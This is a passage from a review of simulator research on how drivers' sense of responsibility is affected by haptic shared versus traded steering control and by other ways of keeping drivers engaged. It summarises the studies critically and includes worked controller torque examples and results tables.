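| Reaction time | 0.18 (p = 0.04) | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Average conflict | 0.16 (not significant) | −0.27 (p = 0.03) |
| Highest steering torque by the driver | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.24 (p = 0.04) |

George and colleagues tentatively suggest that later or larger interventions may stand out more to drivers. This fits the results for reaction time and torque. But under traded control, drivers felt more responsible in trials with a higher peak torque and less responsible in trials with more conflict, although pushing hard can itself create conflict.

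These links could also be due to chance. The separate analyses tested 126 slopes (nine measures by seven ratings in two modes) at a threshold of 0.05, with no correction for multiple tests. About six would be significant on average even if no real links existed, and the researchers found nine. They accepted the risk of false positives because they wanted leads for future experiments, and the responsibility results are useful only as leads.

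Even if late reactions were linked to felt responsibility, they would be a poor design target, because nobody should encourage drivers to wait longer before saving a motorcyclist. George and colleagues also warn that increasing the need for intervention may make a system less safe. In the dissertation, Suryana concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether a system meets the tracing condition of meaningful human control.

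### The four remarks behind the advice

After the last trial, participants answered open questions about their experience. One question asked whether there had been situations in which they did not feel responsible for the driving task. Four of the answers that George and colleagues report correspond closely to the design advice:

- Under shared control, one participant felt less responsible when the car seemed to force them into certain moves.
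- Under traded control, another felt less responsible when physically disengaged from the wheel, which they could leave to operate by itself.
- A third named monotonous driving on a straight road.
- A fourth named situations with little traffic.

Each remark came from one of 24 people, in reply to a question that invited examples of low responsibility. Such answers can show that an experience is possible and suggest what may have caused it, but they don't establish how common it is or how much it changed anyone's feeling of responsibility.

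The participant who felt forced also gave another reason for feeling less responsible. Although they could intervene, they knew the car could complete the manoeuvre without them. The same driver may therefore feel forced at one moment and redundant at another during a single drive.

Participants also described what made them feel more responsible. One mentioned safety-critical situations such as overtaking. The participant who felt less responsible in light traffic said they felt more responsible because they were using the system for the first time and did not yet trust it. Another said they knew they were responsible even when they were not actively steering.

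In the researchers' summary of the answers, a driving style different from the participant's own also raised responsibility, while moments of shared intent under traded control lowered it. This complicates the idea that automation should simply do what the driver wants, because the driver may then feel understood but have less reason to think of the driving as theirs. In Douer and Meyer's model, causal responsibility similarly rises when the operator's preferences differ from the automation's.

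Two researchers judged which factors were present in the answers. They agreed on 38 of 57 factors, or 67 per cent. If both had marked factors at random, but as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on about 72 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore slightly negative, at −0.20.

George and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleading when the coders never agree that a factor is absent, as happened here. They prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.54. Suryana reports better agreement on a set of 53 items, at 79 per cent with an AC1 of 0.75. The coders settled their disagreements through discussion. Weak initial agreement makes the summary of factors less dependable, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the four participants wrote.

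### Two meanings of "forced"

The paper describes the effect of force on responsibility in two different ways. In the results, one participant who felt forced into certain moves felt less responsible. In the discussion, some drivers under shared control felt "forced into responsibility" by opposing torque or abrupt interventions.

In the first description, force makes the driver feel less responsible. The automation pulls the wheel to the right, and the driver fails to stop it or gives in, then regards the manoeuvre as the car's doing. In the coercion experiments, people likewise felt less responsible for pressing a key when ordered to, and less still when the experimenter pressed their finger down.

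In the other description, force makes the driver take responsibility. The automation steers towards the motorcyclist, and the driver's only acceptable choice is to steer against it. The driver did not create the danger but has to prevent the crash, and may feel very responsible and resent it.

Ratings of responsibility should fall in one case and rise in the other. A driver could even feel little responsibility for the swerve while feeling a great deal for the motorcyclist's safety. A single rating of "the driving task" would combine the two.

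Suryana writes that more conflict made drivers feel less responsible under shared control, and that less conflict did so under traded control. The slopes from the recordings point the other way in both modes, at 0.16 under shared control (not significant) and −0.27 under traded control. The participant's remark could still be right, because it concerned particular moves rather than the average over a trial. But only written answers support the claim about shared control.

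The two meanings call for different remedies. If the wheel's force takes responsibility from the driver, designers can make the wheel gentler or quicker to yield. If the force imposes responsibility, a gentler wheel makes the automation's mistakes easier to correct, but the driver still has to correct them. Reducing that burden requires automation that makes fewer dangerous errors, or rules that do not place all the blame on the driver.

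### From the results to the guidelines

George and colleagues advise designers to avoid extremes in which drivers feel "forced by high conflict or disengaged through passivity". They seem to mean force that takes responsibility away from drivers, since they say that both a dominant system and an overly independent one can reduce responsibility. The advice is a reasonable inference from theories of agency and attention, and the four remarks are consistent with it. But the advice does not follow from the ratings, which did not differ reliably between modes, or from either prediction about responsibility.

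The part about force has somewhat more support than the part about passivity. Conflict was associated with feeling less understood, and participants complained about steering forces that opposed their intentions. But feeling misunderstood doesn't necessarily make drivers feel less responsible. A driver who thinks the car has misunderstood the situation may watch the car more closely.

The experiment had no low-demand condition. Every automated trial included repeated overtaking, oncoming traffic and a failure that required intervention. The remarks about straight roads and low traffic may refer to brief quiet stretches between these events. The eight automated trials lasted only about 14 minutes in total, with questionnaires in between, so participants had little chance to become passive as drivers might after an hour on an empty motorway.

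To test the advice about passivity, researchers would need to compare long drives on quiet and busy roads, with most of the drives free of failures. Participants would also need to control their speed, because a driver in a real car who sees the automation closing in on a motorcyclist can brake as well as steer. Real danger might make people more cautious than they were in the simulator, and experienced owners might trust the system more than these participants, many of whom had little exposure to automated cars.

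The paper's other guidelines are to make interventions effortless, communicate clearly what the automation is going to do, and divide authority clearly. Effortless intervention has the most direct support, because participants said that being able to override the car easily made them feel more in control. The researchers also call reminders of accountability essential, but all participants received the same instructions, so the experiment offers no evidence that reminders work.

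Suryana goes further in one of the propositions offered for debate alongside the dissertation, proposing that the only way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is to ensure that they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The proposition refers to chapters about Tesla drivers rather than to the simulator experiment. The high ratings in the simulator fit this claim, since danger was always near, but without safe trials for comparison they fit several other explanations equally well.

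## Simulator experiments on steering force and control authority

The Delft experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering, each with fixed settings. In other simulator experiments, researchers have varied how hard the wheel pushes, which path it pushes towards and when it gives way. They mostly measured torque, lane position and acceptance rather than how responsible drivers felt. The results are still relevant to responsibility because they show how much conflict a design creates and how much steering it leaves to the driver.

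### From path error to wheel torque

A haptic shared controller needs a reference path, the line its designers want the car to follow. Many times a second, it compares the car's position and heading with this path and calculates the wheel angle that would bring the car back. A motor then pushes the wheel towards that angle. The driver feels the torque and can go along with it or resist. The resulting wheel angle steers the car.

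Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, published the settings of one such controller. On a straight road, leaving out the wheel's inertia and damping, a simplified version needs only two equations:

θ_c = (K_y × Δy + K_ψ × Δψ) / K₀

τ = K × (θ_c − θ)

- θ_c is the wheel angle that the controller aims for, in degrees to the right.
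- Δy is how far the car is to the left of the reference path, in metres. Its gain, K_y, is 0.3 newton metres per metre.
- Δψ is how far the car points to the left of the path, in radians. Its gain, K_ψ, is 2.0 newton metres per radian.
- K₀ is the wheel's stiffness in manual driving, 0.0085 newton metres per degree.
- θ is the actual wheel angle, in degrees to the right.
- K is the wheel's stiffness with the controller on, from 0.0085 (weak) to 0.0255 (strong).
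- τ is the torque to the left that the driver must apply to hold the wheel at θ.

The wheel behaves as if a spring tied it to the target angle. In this design, the spring's stiffness, K, sets the automation's control authority.

Suppose a driver moves half a metre to the left of the reference path to give a cyclist more room, and then drives parallel to it. The controller's target steering-wheel angle is then 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0085, or 17.6 degrees to the right. To keep the wheel straight, the driver has to apply a torque of 0.15 newton metres at the weak setting and 0.45 at the strong one. If the driver then turns the wheel 20 degrees to the left to pass a second cyclist, the difference between the actual and target angles grows to 37.6 degrees.

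| Torque the driver must hold (Nm) | No controller | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel straight, car 0.5 m left of the path | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Wheel turned 20° left | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Wheel turned 20° left, car also pointing 3° left | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.27 |

None of these torques is large. At the rim of a wheel of 20-centimetre radius, 0.96 newton metres takes about 5 newtons, the weight of half a litre of water. But that is nearly six times the torque for the same turn without a controller, and it lasts as long as the driver stays out. Guidance becomes a struggle when the driver has to keep overcoming it to do something deliberate. Zwaan and colleagues chose the strong setting by trial, using the highest multiple of the weak one that would not lead drivers to report dissatisfaction.

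In a simulation by Zwaan and colleagues, when the driver and controller aimed for different angles, tensing the driver's arms brought the wheel closer to the driver's intended angle but increased the opposing torques. When both aimed for the same angle, the extra stiffness did not change either torque, so a stiff wheel is unpleasant only when the two disagree.

In bends, the controller also applies feedforward torque, which acts before any error arises. Zwaan and colleagues set this to 80 per cent of the torque the bend required. At 100 per cent, the car would follow the reference path without the driver's help as long as nothing disturbed it.

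### Where conflict comes from

In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) separate conflicts between driver and automation over the manoeuvre, such as whether to overtake, from conflicts over the path for a manoeuvre that both intend. They simulated overtaking with a computer model of a driver's body, after checking the model's relaxed and tense arms against measurements from eight people. Conflict led to unsafe manoeuvres and a higher workload, while overtaking without conflict improved performance and took less effort.

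A modest difference between the driver's path and the controller's can increase steering conflict. In *Haptic steering support*, Huijsing (2022) simulated a driver and a controller taking a bend together at 80 km/h. When both followed the same path, their torques opposed each other 0.6 per cent of the time. When the driver cut the corner sharply and the controller cut it moderately, this rose to 5.7 per cent and the average conflict torque increased about sixfold.

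In the same simulations, a stiffer wheel made conflict worse even when driver and controller had the same reference path. Doubling the wheel's stiffness more than tripled the average conflict torque, and tripling it raised the torque sevenfold. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the simulated driver could not adjust their arms to a stiffer wheel as a real driver would.

A driver and controller can also conflict when they make the same turn at different times. Zwaan and colleagues simulated this by giving both the same steering movements five seconds apart, which produced alternating periods of conflict and agreement. When people drove with Huijsing's controller at high levels of support, the remaining conflict occurred as they entered and left curves, when small differences in timing matter most.

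### Fitting the path to the driver

The most direct remedy for steering conflict is a reference path that drivers would choose themselves. Drivers may reject automation whose path differs from theirs, according to *Reducing conflicts in haptic shared control during curve negotiation*, a Delft thesis. *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) tested this remedy with 16 drivers. In the first session, the drivers steered unaided through ten curves at 86 km/h, and the researchers fitted a reference path to their average line. In the second, the same drivers used a controller that followed this path and an older one that aimed for the centre of the lane 0.7 seconds ahead.

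Conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent with the new controller, and drivers applied less than a third as much torque, but they did not rate the controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than the old one or manual driving. The new controller also had feedforward, which the old one lacked, so the improvement did not come from the path alone.

Huijsing reports that fully personalising the path to each driver had not significantly improved subjective acceptance in earlier studies, and therefore used a single path for all drivers that cut corners moderately.

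More recent work emphasises feedforward. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, published in 2026, reports 70 per cent less torque conflict and 81 per cent less steering effort. The same figures appear in Huijsing's thesis, so they probably come from one experiment, which tested six levels of feedforward, from none to full. The fall in conflict is between no feedforward and full feedforward, while the fall in effort is relative to manual driving.

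Drivers accepted full feedforward most readily, but it also left them the least steering to do, so reducing conflict this way may encourage passivity. Huijsing's measure of steering effort depends on squared torque, so an 81 per cent drop in effort does not mean that drivers applied 81 per cent less torque, but they still contributed much less than in manual driving.

### Guiding only when needed

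Designers can also leave a dead band around the reference path, within which the controller applies no corrective torque. Suppose the band in the cyclist example extends 0.3 metres to each side and the controller corrects only the error beyond it. The controller then responds to an error of 0.2 metres instead of 0.5, and the torque needed to keep the wheel straight at the strong setting drops from 0.45 to 0.18 newton metres.

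*Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which guidance improved drivers' performance both when it was continuous and when it began only beyond a threshold. The dead band below such a threshold lets drivers choose their place in the lane, but while the car is inside it, they cannot tell from the wheel whether the controller is on.

Zwaan and colleagues tested a gentler version of this idea, in which authority depends on risk. They measured risk as the time until the car would cross a lane marking if it continued as it was. The wheel had its ordinary manual stiffness when this time was above two seconds, and the stiffness rose smoothly to three times that value as the time fell from two seconds towards zero.

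Fourteen people drove 7.3 kilometres with 16 curves at 86 km/h, in lanes 3.6 or 2.2 metres wide. They drove manually, with the steering stiffness fixed at a weak or strong level, and with two adaptive controllers. One controller stiffened the wheel in both directions. The other stiffened it only against steering towards the nearby lane marking, so the driver could easily steer away from it.

In the narrow lanes, both adaptive controllers produced significantly less conflict torque than the fixed strong one. Safety margins did not differ significantly between the controllers, including the weak one. Zwaan and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptation preserves the benefits of a stiff wheel, but the experiment provides little evidence that a stiff wheel was safer than a weak one.

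Time to a lane marking is also an incomplete measure of risk. A driver who crosses the line on purpose to avoid a cyclist would find the wheel stiffest just when they need to turn it. Resisting only movement towards the line does not solve this, because the driver has to move that way to avoid the cyclist. The controller would need to detect the cyclist as well, and if it could do that reliably, the driver would have less need to intervene.

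### Giving way to the driver

A driver who keeps steering against the controller's torque probably does so on purpose. The controller could respond by reducing its torque the longer the driver persists, or by changing its plan. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) describes an early lane-keeping system that could change its plan. It used the torque applied by driver and system, along with the car's sideways speed, to estimate how well the two were cooperating. If the driver was steering into the next lane, the system could switch to following that lane instead of pulling the car back.

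In a simulator, a system that gave way to persistent steering made driver-initiated lane changes smoother and significantly improved lane keeping. It did not significantly change the driver's torque, so the smoother lane changes do not show that drivers had to push less. This kind of system also has to rule out other causes of a steady push, such as a drowsy driver leaning on the wheel.

Shen and colleagues used shared control to teach racing in a simulator, and reduced the assistance over a series of drives rather than within a single conflict. The assistance level ranged from 100 to 0 and depended on the driver's performance. At 100, the motor cancelled the driver's torque, so the automation had full control. This cancelling torque faded out between 100 and 60. Below 60, the automation's steering torque weakened, until at 0 the driver felt only the road.

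The experiment compared drivers who trained with fading assistance, full assistance or no assistance. Those who trained with fading assistance performed better and more consistently than the other two groups. The finding supports the idea that drivers should take over more of the steering as they improve. But these drivers were learning to race, which is a demanding task with an obvious goal, while an experienced driver on a quiet motorway has little left to learn about staying in lane.

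In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020) made control authority depend on the driver's grip. An armband measured electrical activity in the driver's forearm muscles. A tight grip may mean that the driver wants control or that they are tense and need help, so the researchers tried both giving the driver more control and giving them more help. Ten men aged 20 to 25 made double lane changes at 50 km/h under five conditions.

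| Guidance | Driver's torque (Nm) | Distance from lane centre after the first change (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Fixed, half strength | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Fixed, full strength | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Weaker as grip tightened | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Stronger as grip tightened | 0.88 | 0.41 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that guidance should weaken as the driver's grip tightens. Drivers finished the first lane change significantly closer to the centre with this kind of guidance than with no guidance or with guidance that strengthened as grip tightened. But their position did not differ significantly from that with either fixed version, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the five conditions.

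The drivers also gripped too lightly to make much use of the adaptation. Their muscle activity averaged about 8 per cent of the maximum, and guidance strength changed in proportion to it. The version that weakened with grip must therefore have run at about 92 per cent of full strength, and the version that strengthened at about 8 per cent, so the experiment mostly compared strong guidance with weak guidance. Testing whether a controller should yield to a tightening grip would require situations in which drivers tighten their grip, such as an unexpected swerve.

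### Braking assistance that drivers did not notice

Assistance that does what the driver is already trying to do need not reduce the sense of agency. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) tested this with automatic braking in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*. Nineteen men drove at about 60 km/h in a fixed simulator. Another car overtook, cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed to 28.8 km/h in high-risk trials or 46.8 km/h in low-risk ones. Oncoming traffic prevented the drivers from steering around it, so they had to brake.

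At the higher risk, a driver who did nothing would have hit the other car in about 3.5 seconds. In half of the 40 trials, the system began braking 0.1 seconds after the other car slowed, while drivers in a pilot test took about 0.7 seconds. The system braked for up to four seconds, and only while the participant's car was faster than the other car. The researchers had not told participants that the system existed.

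After each trial, participants rated their control over the car's speed from 1 to 7. Average ratings were above 5.1 in every condition and did not differ significantly between assisted and manual braking (p = 0.89). Participants rated their own driving higher when they had help (p = 0.03), and they kept a steadier speed afterwards (p < 0.001). The distance to the other car was not significantly steadier. Nobody crashed in either condition.

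In an earlier study by the same group, driving automation had considerably reduced the sense of agency. Wen and colleagues attribute the better result here to shared intentions, since the system slowed the car when the driver also wanted to slow down. They also consider a simpler explanation, that participants didn't notice the help. Participants had no reason to suspect it, and most would have pressed the brake moments after the system did. The experiment had no condition in which participants knew about the assistance or disagreed with it.

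If drivers credit themselves with the system's braking, their sense of agency is high partly because they are mistaken. This may do little harm in a four-second emergency, but over months of driving it could lead them to believe they react faster than they do. The result also concerns how much control drivers felt over the car's speed, and participants never rated how responsible they felt for avoiding the crash.

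Drivers may stay more alert when assistance is worse. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment with three versions of automatic emergency braking. Drivers were most engaged with a version that missed half of the potential collisions, and all of them completed the course without crashing. With the more sensitive versions, many drivers failed to react to dangers that the system had not detected. Wen and colleagues doubt that designers should deliberately weaken a system, because this could make driving less safe and more tiring.

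### The case for sharing and the case for trading

The choice between shared and traded control has divided researchers at Delft for years. de Winter and colleagues turned a debate from their lectures into an article in 2022, with Joost de Winter defending traded control, David Abbink defending haptic shared control and Bastiaan Petermeijer looking for common ground. They start from six pitfalls of automation:

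- **Loss of awareness.** Drivers lose track of the traffic or of which functions are switched on.
- **Deskilling.** Drivers lose manual skills through lack of practice, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect.
- **Unbalanced workload.** Long idle periods alternate with sudden, heavy demands.
- **Behavioural adaptation.** Drivers use up a safety benefit, for example by driving faster.
- **Misuse.** Drivers rely on the automation more than it deserves.
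- **Disuse.** Drivers switch off or ignore automation that would have helped them.

Abbink argues that these problems come from traded control rather than from automation itself. Airlines can trade control because they select and train their pilots, who usually have more time to react. Most drivers lack that training and time. With shared control, drivers feel what the automation is doing and can correct it without switching it off. In a 2008 simulator study, the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers supervising the automation left the road.

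Abbink argues that traded control is the best solution once carmakers accept responsibility for what the automation does, but that drivers should share the steering with the automation as long as they remain responsible and may have to step in at any time. On this view, every Level 2 car should have shared control.

De Winter replies that shared control keeps human error in the system and adds conflict between driver and car over steering. Its benefits in ordinary driving are small. On one narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with haptic guidance and 8.7 centimetres without. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, so behavioural adaptation affects shared control too. Guidance may also cause deskilling, because people who practise a movement with physical help often learn it less well.

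De Winter thinks conflicts are inevitable because no software can always predict what a driver intends. De Winter also considers the sensor failure before a curve an extreme case, and prefers to compare all the crashes that each design would cause or prevent. The main example comes from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. If the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest, de Winter calculates that there would be 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies under traded control, 55 under strong shared control and 228 under weak shared control.

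This calculation is persuasive for emergencies, in which a computer can react before a person understands the danger. It is less relevant to hours of supervision. The 99 per cent figure is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out cases in which the automation does nothing, such as when it fails to detect a motorcyclist. In those cases, traded control also led to more collisions than shared control.

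Petermeijer accuses both Abbink and De Winter of selecting convenient evidence. Abbink's claim that steering along with the automation keeps drivers attentive is plausible, but little evidence supports it, and a driver who has used shared control for a long time might hold the wheel while thinking about something else. In appealing to human error, De Winter overlooks that the law holds drivers responsible for nearly everything a car does.

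The proposed common ground is that the better design depends on how complex the surroundings are. In simple surroundings, automation makes few mistakes and can request a takeover early, so traded control works best. In moderately complex surroundings, its limits are harder to predict, and a driver who is already steering can correct it at once. In very complex surroundings, such as a busy city centre, the driver may have to steer alone. Petermeijer's curves illustrating this are hypothetical, and nobody has measured where they cross.

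### Shared control on an empty road

Researchers often propose shared control as a remedy for passivity, but passivity is most likely on simple roads, where de Winter and colleagues recommend traded control instead. The control law helps explain why shared control has difficulty there. When the car is close to its reference path on a straight road, both errors and the torque are near zero, so the driver feels almost nothing through the wheel and has almost nothing to correct. A controller that adapts to risk is also weakest on such a road, because the car is rarely about to cross a line.

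Stronger guidance would not necessarily help, because it holds the car closer to the path, which leaves the driver even less to do, and pushes back harder when they move over in the lane. Weaker guidance or a wide dead band would make the driver steer more, but they would largely be driving manually again. A driver who bought the system to make long journeys easier might then switch it off, which is the pitfall of disuse.

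Traded control is not an obvious answer either. De Winter and colleagues recommend it for simple roads, provided the car has proper safeguards, such as the ability to bring itself to safety, and drivers get ample time to take over. A Level 2 car on an empty motorway may drive well for hours but can still fail without warning. Such a road suits traded control, but Abbink recommends shared control for drivers in this legal position.

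These experiments cannot settle the matter because they were too short and eventful. At the speeds used, Zwaan and colleagues' course took about five minutes and Scholtens and colleagues' took about two and a half. Both courses had frequent curves. Wen and colleagues' trials lasted less than half a minute. Most of the decline in vigilance occurs in the first 15 minutes of watching, so drivers in these studies had little time to withdraw, however they shared the steering with the car.

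## Simulator experiments on keeping drivers involved when little happens

When the road is empty and the driver has almost nothing to correct with the steering wheel, designers can give the driver other tasks. The car can display a question about the traffic, wait for permission before it overtakes, or return the steering to the driver for a few minutes. Researchers have tested these ideas in simulators, mainly to see whether drivers watch the road more closely and take over sooner. Only one of the experiments below, in which drivers started manoeuvres themselves, included a question about how responsible they felt.

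Several of the experiments simulated Level 3 automation, which issues takeover requests. Responding to a request is easier than noticing a silent failure, as drivers may have to do at Level 2, so the results may overstate how well the same measures would work there.

### Questions about the road

A conversational prompt requires an answer and can come at any time, whereas an attention reminder follows a sign that the driver has stopped paying attention. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes two experiments that the psychologists Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng published on conversational prompts in January 2025.

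Each prompt combined a beep with a written question. Some questions were about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 miles per hour or whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance, and others were small talk, such as whether the driver had eaten breakfast. A driver looks in the mirror to answer the question about the vehicle behind, but can answer the one about breakfast from memory.

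In the first experiment, 24 people each made six drives in a simulated partly automated car and had to take over at some point in every drive. They received driving-related questions, small talk or no questions, with or without a notification when it was time to take over. Questions came about once a minute, and between them participants could use their phones or do other things.

Drivers took over most promptly when they were answering driving-related questions. They also monitored the road better and crashed less often. Small talk helped less, but drivers still did better with it than with no questions. The takeover notifications also improved performance.

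Feng thinks small talk helped because drivers with too little to do get bored, which fits underload theories of vigilance. In earlier work, spoken questions as trivial as whether January is the first month of the year also helped drivers stay attentive, according to Rice University's *New Rice U. research finds verbal prompts can make semi-automated driving safer*.

In Bai and Feng's second experiment, 24 new participants made the same drives but could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. Takeovers got worse in all conditions, and the questions made almost no difference.

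The anagrams were mentally demanding and paid, so the experiment cannot show whether the effort or the money made the prompts fail. NC State emphasises the effort. If the money mattered more, drivers might ignore the prompts even during an easy task, such as reading messages they were eager to see. Either way, prompts work for a mildly bored driver but fail for one absorbed in something else, who is more dangerous.

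Bai and Feng measured monitoring and takeovers but did not measure how responsible drivers felt. One participant said the driving-related questions made them feel more alert and in control, which is closer to a sense of agency. But prompts could instead weaken responsibility if drivers learn to wait for the car to tell them when to look. It is also unclear how long people would tolerate the prompts. At one question a minute, a two-hour motorway journey would include 120, and a driver who has answered the first 50 may answer the rest without looking up.

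### Conversation, games and vibrations

A voice assistant can ask similar questions as part of a longer conversation while leaving the driver's eyes free. Mahajan, Large and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, tested one that talked about the traffic and the road. Each of the 24 participants made one simulated drive with the assistant and one without, and the car requested a takeover near the end of both.

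With the assistant, drivers looked more often at the road, traffic signals and roadside objects before being asked to take over. In a statistical model of takeover times, a timely takeover was 39 per cent more likely with the assistant. However, *ELI*, a paper on a conversational driving assistant, points out that a quick takeover may still be a poor one, because the driver can grab the wheel without understanding the traffic or the reason for the request.

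Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014), in *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, found that games and conversation improved people's driving at the time, but did not speed up their responses to later events. If that holds for motorway journeys, a ten-minute quiz would probably not help a driver respond faster after it ended. The car would have to keep the quiz going to maintain any benefit, and the driver might become absorbed in it, as Bai and Feng's participants did in their anagrams.

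Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, instead tried to keep people informed while they were looking elsewhere. Participants played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulator while a Level 4 system, which needs no supervision within its operating conditions, drove the car. For some of them, a vibrating device signalled what was happening on the road. Pandey chose touch because the game already occupied participants' eyes and ears and, in theory, people handle two tasks better when the tasks use different senses.

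People who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the road and traffic correctly, and they looked up less often. They played the game about as well as the others and did not find the vibrations disruptive.

Knowing more while looking up less is a good result at Level 4 but could be dangerous at Level 2, because vibrations in a real car could convey only what the sensors had detected. If the sensors missed a motorcyclist, the driver would feel nothing and might assume the road was clear. Vibrations that made drivers look up more often would suit Level 2 better, but Pandey's experiment offers no evidence that vibrations can do this.

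### Starting and approving manoeuvres

A driver can also leave the steering to the car but still make the decisions. In *Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving*, Siebert, Radtke and colleagues (2019) studied how this affects how responsible drivers feel. They fitted a simulator with a small lever between the seats, built from a joystick, that let drivers start lane changes and overtaking and adjust the distance to the vehicle ahead. The car then carried out the manoeuvre.

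The 42 participants, recruited on a university campus, drove manually, drove with the lever, and rode in a fully automated car where they could only watch. In all three conditions, a recorded voice announced the right manoeuvre for the situation. Afterwards, the participants rated three statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

| Statement | Manual driving | Lever | Full automation |
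|---|---|---|---|
| I was always in control | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| I could always intervene in time | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| If an accident happens, I am responsible | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

The lever raised drivers' ratings of their responsibility for an accident by about one point compared with full automation, and these ratings did not differ significantly from those for manual driving. The lever did not significantly improve drivers' belief that they could intervene in time.

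This is encouraging for a designer who wants drivers to care about what the car does, but it is also an example of responsibility exceeding ability. A driver who starts an overtaking manoeuvre with a lever has good reason to feel responsible for choosing to overtake, but less reason to feel responsible for how the car then steers.

The participants had even less control than they thought. Siebert and colleagues told them that the lever recognised different movements, but in the lane-change and overtaking situations any movement started the manoeuvre that the researchers had planned. The voice had already announced that manoeuvre, so participants did not really decide anything. The higher rating may have come just from starting the manoeuvre. If so, a carmaker could produce the same feeling with a control that did very little.

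The comparison with full automation probably exaggerates the benefit for Level 2, because participants in that condition could not intervene, whereas a Level 2 driver can steer or brake at any time. The question was also about accidents, while George and colleagues asked about "the driving task", so the two sets of ratings are not comparable. Because the voice told participants when to act, the experiment cannot show how often drivers would use the lever on their own.

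Production cars more often propose a manoeuvre and leave the driver to accept or refuse it. *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of doing this in a moving simulator with 40 drivers. After about five minutes of automated driving at 60 km/h on a straight motorway, the car came up behind traffic travelling at 20 km/h, while the next lane was moving freely. Each driver faced this situation with each of four versions of a Level 3 system and could take the wheel at any time.

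| What the system did | Manual lane changes | Automatic lane changes | Average time gap to traffic in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed down and followed | 34 | None possible | 1.12 s |
| Suggested that the driver overtake | 37 | None possible | 0.83 s |
| Overtook if the driver pressed a button | 2 | 36 | 0.47 s |
| Overtook after 6 seconds unless the driver pressed a button | 9 | 25 | 0.55 s |

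Drivers spent less time looking away from the road and mirrors with the two versions that could overtake by themselves. Muslim and colleagues conclude that sharing decisions with the system made drivers more engaged. But requiring approval reduced glances away no more than giving drivers six seconds to object. Drivers' ratings of how much control they felt did not differ significantly between any of the four versions.

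Approving a lane change did not ensure that drivers checked whether it was safe. Everyone who changed lanes manually first looked in the mirror for at least two seconds. Of the 36 drivers who pressed a button to approve the lane change, 11 never looked in the mirror. When the car changed lanes unless the driver objected, six did not look. A button press gives the carmaker a record that the driver agreed, which could make it easier to blame a driver who did not know what was in the next lane.

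Confirming with a glance in the wing mirror, as in BMW's system, can also become a habit, but it at least gives the driver some chance of seeing an approaching car.

Neither the lever nor the button helps much on an empty road, because there is nobody to overtake. If the car proposed lane changes just to keep its driver busy, each unnecessary change would add some risk, and drivers would soon notice that their decisions made no difference.

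### Planned spells of manual driving

A car can return the steering to the driver for a while whatever the traffic. The idea comes from 1990s research on automation. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which operators monitored an automated system better after temporarily controlling it themselves. In another experiment from that period, people alternated between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The shorter cycles improved their performance but made them work harder, and the researchers judged very short cycles disruptive.

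Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness*, tested a longer simulated car drive, lasting 31 minutes. The 115 participants were spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 70. One group used automation throughout. The other drove manually for ten minutes in the middle, then returned to automation for ten minutes. Both groups then received a takeover request shortly before they would have crashed.

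The researchers measured drowsiness by participants' own ratings and blink length. By the time of the request, the period of manual driving no longer had a significant effect on either measure. It made no significant difference to how younger drivers responded, but older drivers who had driven manually steered and braked significantly later than those who had not. Wu and colleagues suggest that older drivers should avoid unnecessary switching between manual and automated driving.

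The benefit had gone after ten minutes, but the experiment does not show when it disappeared. If it lasts about five minutes, a car would have to return the wheel every five minutes to keep its driver alert, and few people would pay for a system that interrupted them so often. Even alternating ten minutes of automated steering with ten minutes of manual steering would leave the driver steering for half of a two-hour journey.

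Wu and colleagues did not ask how responsible drivers felt. There is little doubt about who is driving during a manual spell, but this may become unclear when the automation resumes. Drivers might even come to see the automated stretches as time off.

### Adjusting the automation to the driver

A fixed timetable is the same for an alert driver and a sleepy one. Adaptive automation tries to adjust to the driver by estimating their state and the demands of the road, choosing which tasks the driver and the car should each do, and checking whether the choice worked. The last section covered controllers that adapt their steering force in this way, but a car can also switch whole functions on and off.

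Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, set out such a loop for the driver, the environment and the vehicle. It is a proposal without an experiment, and its goal is to reduce the risk of collisions, near misses and traffic violations rather than to strengthen felt responsibility. For a road of constant complexity, they combine the shortcomings of driver and car in one formula:

CD = VED + DID − 1

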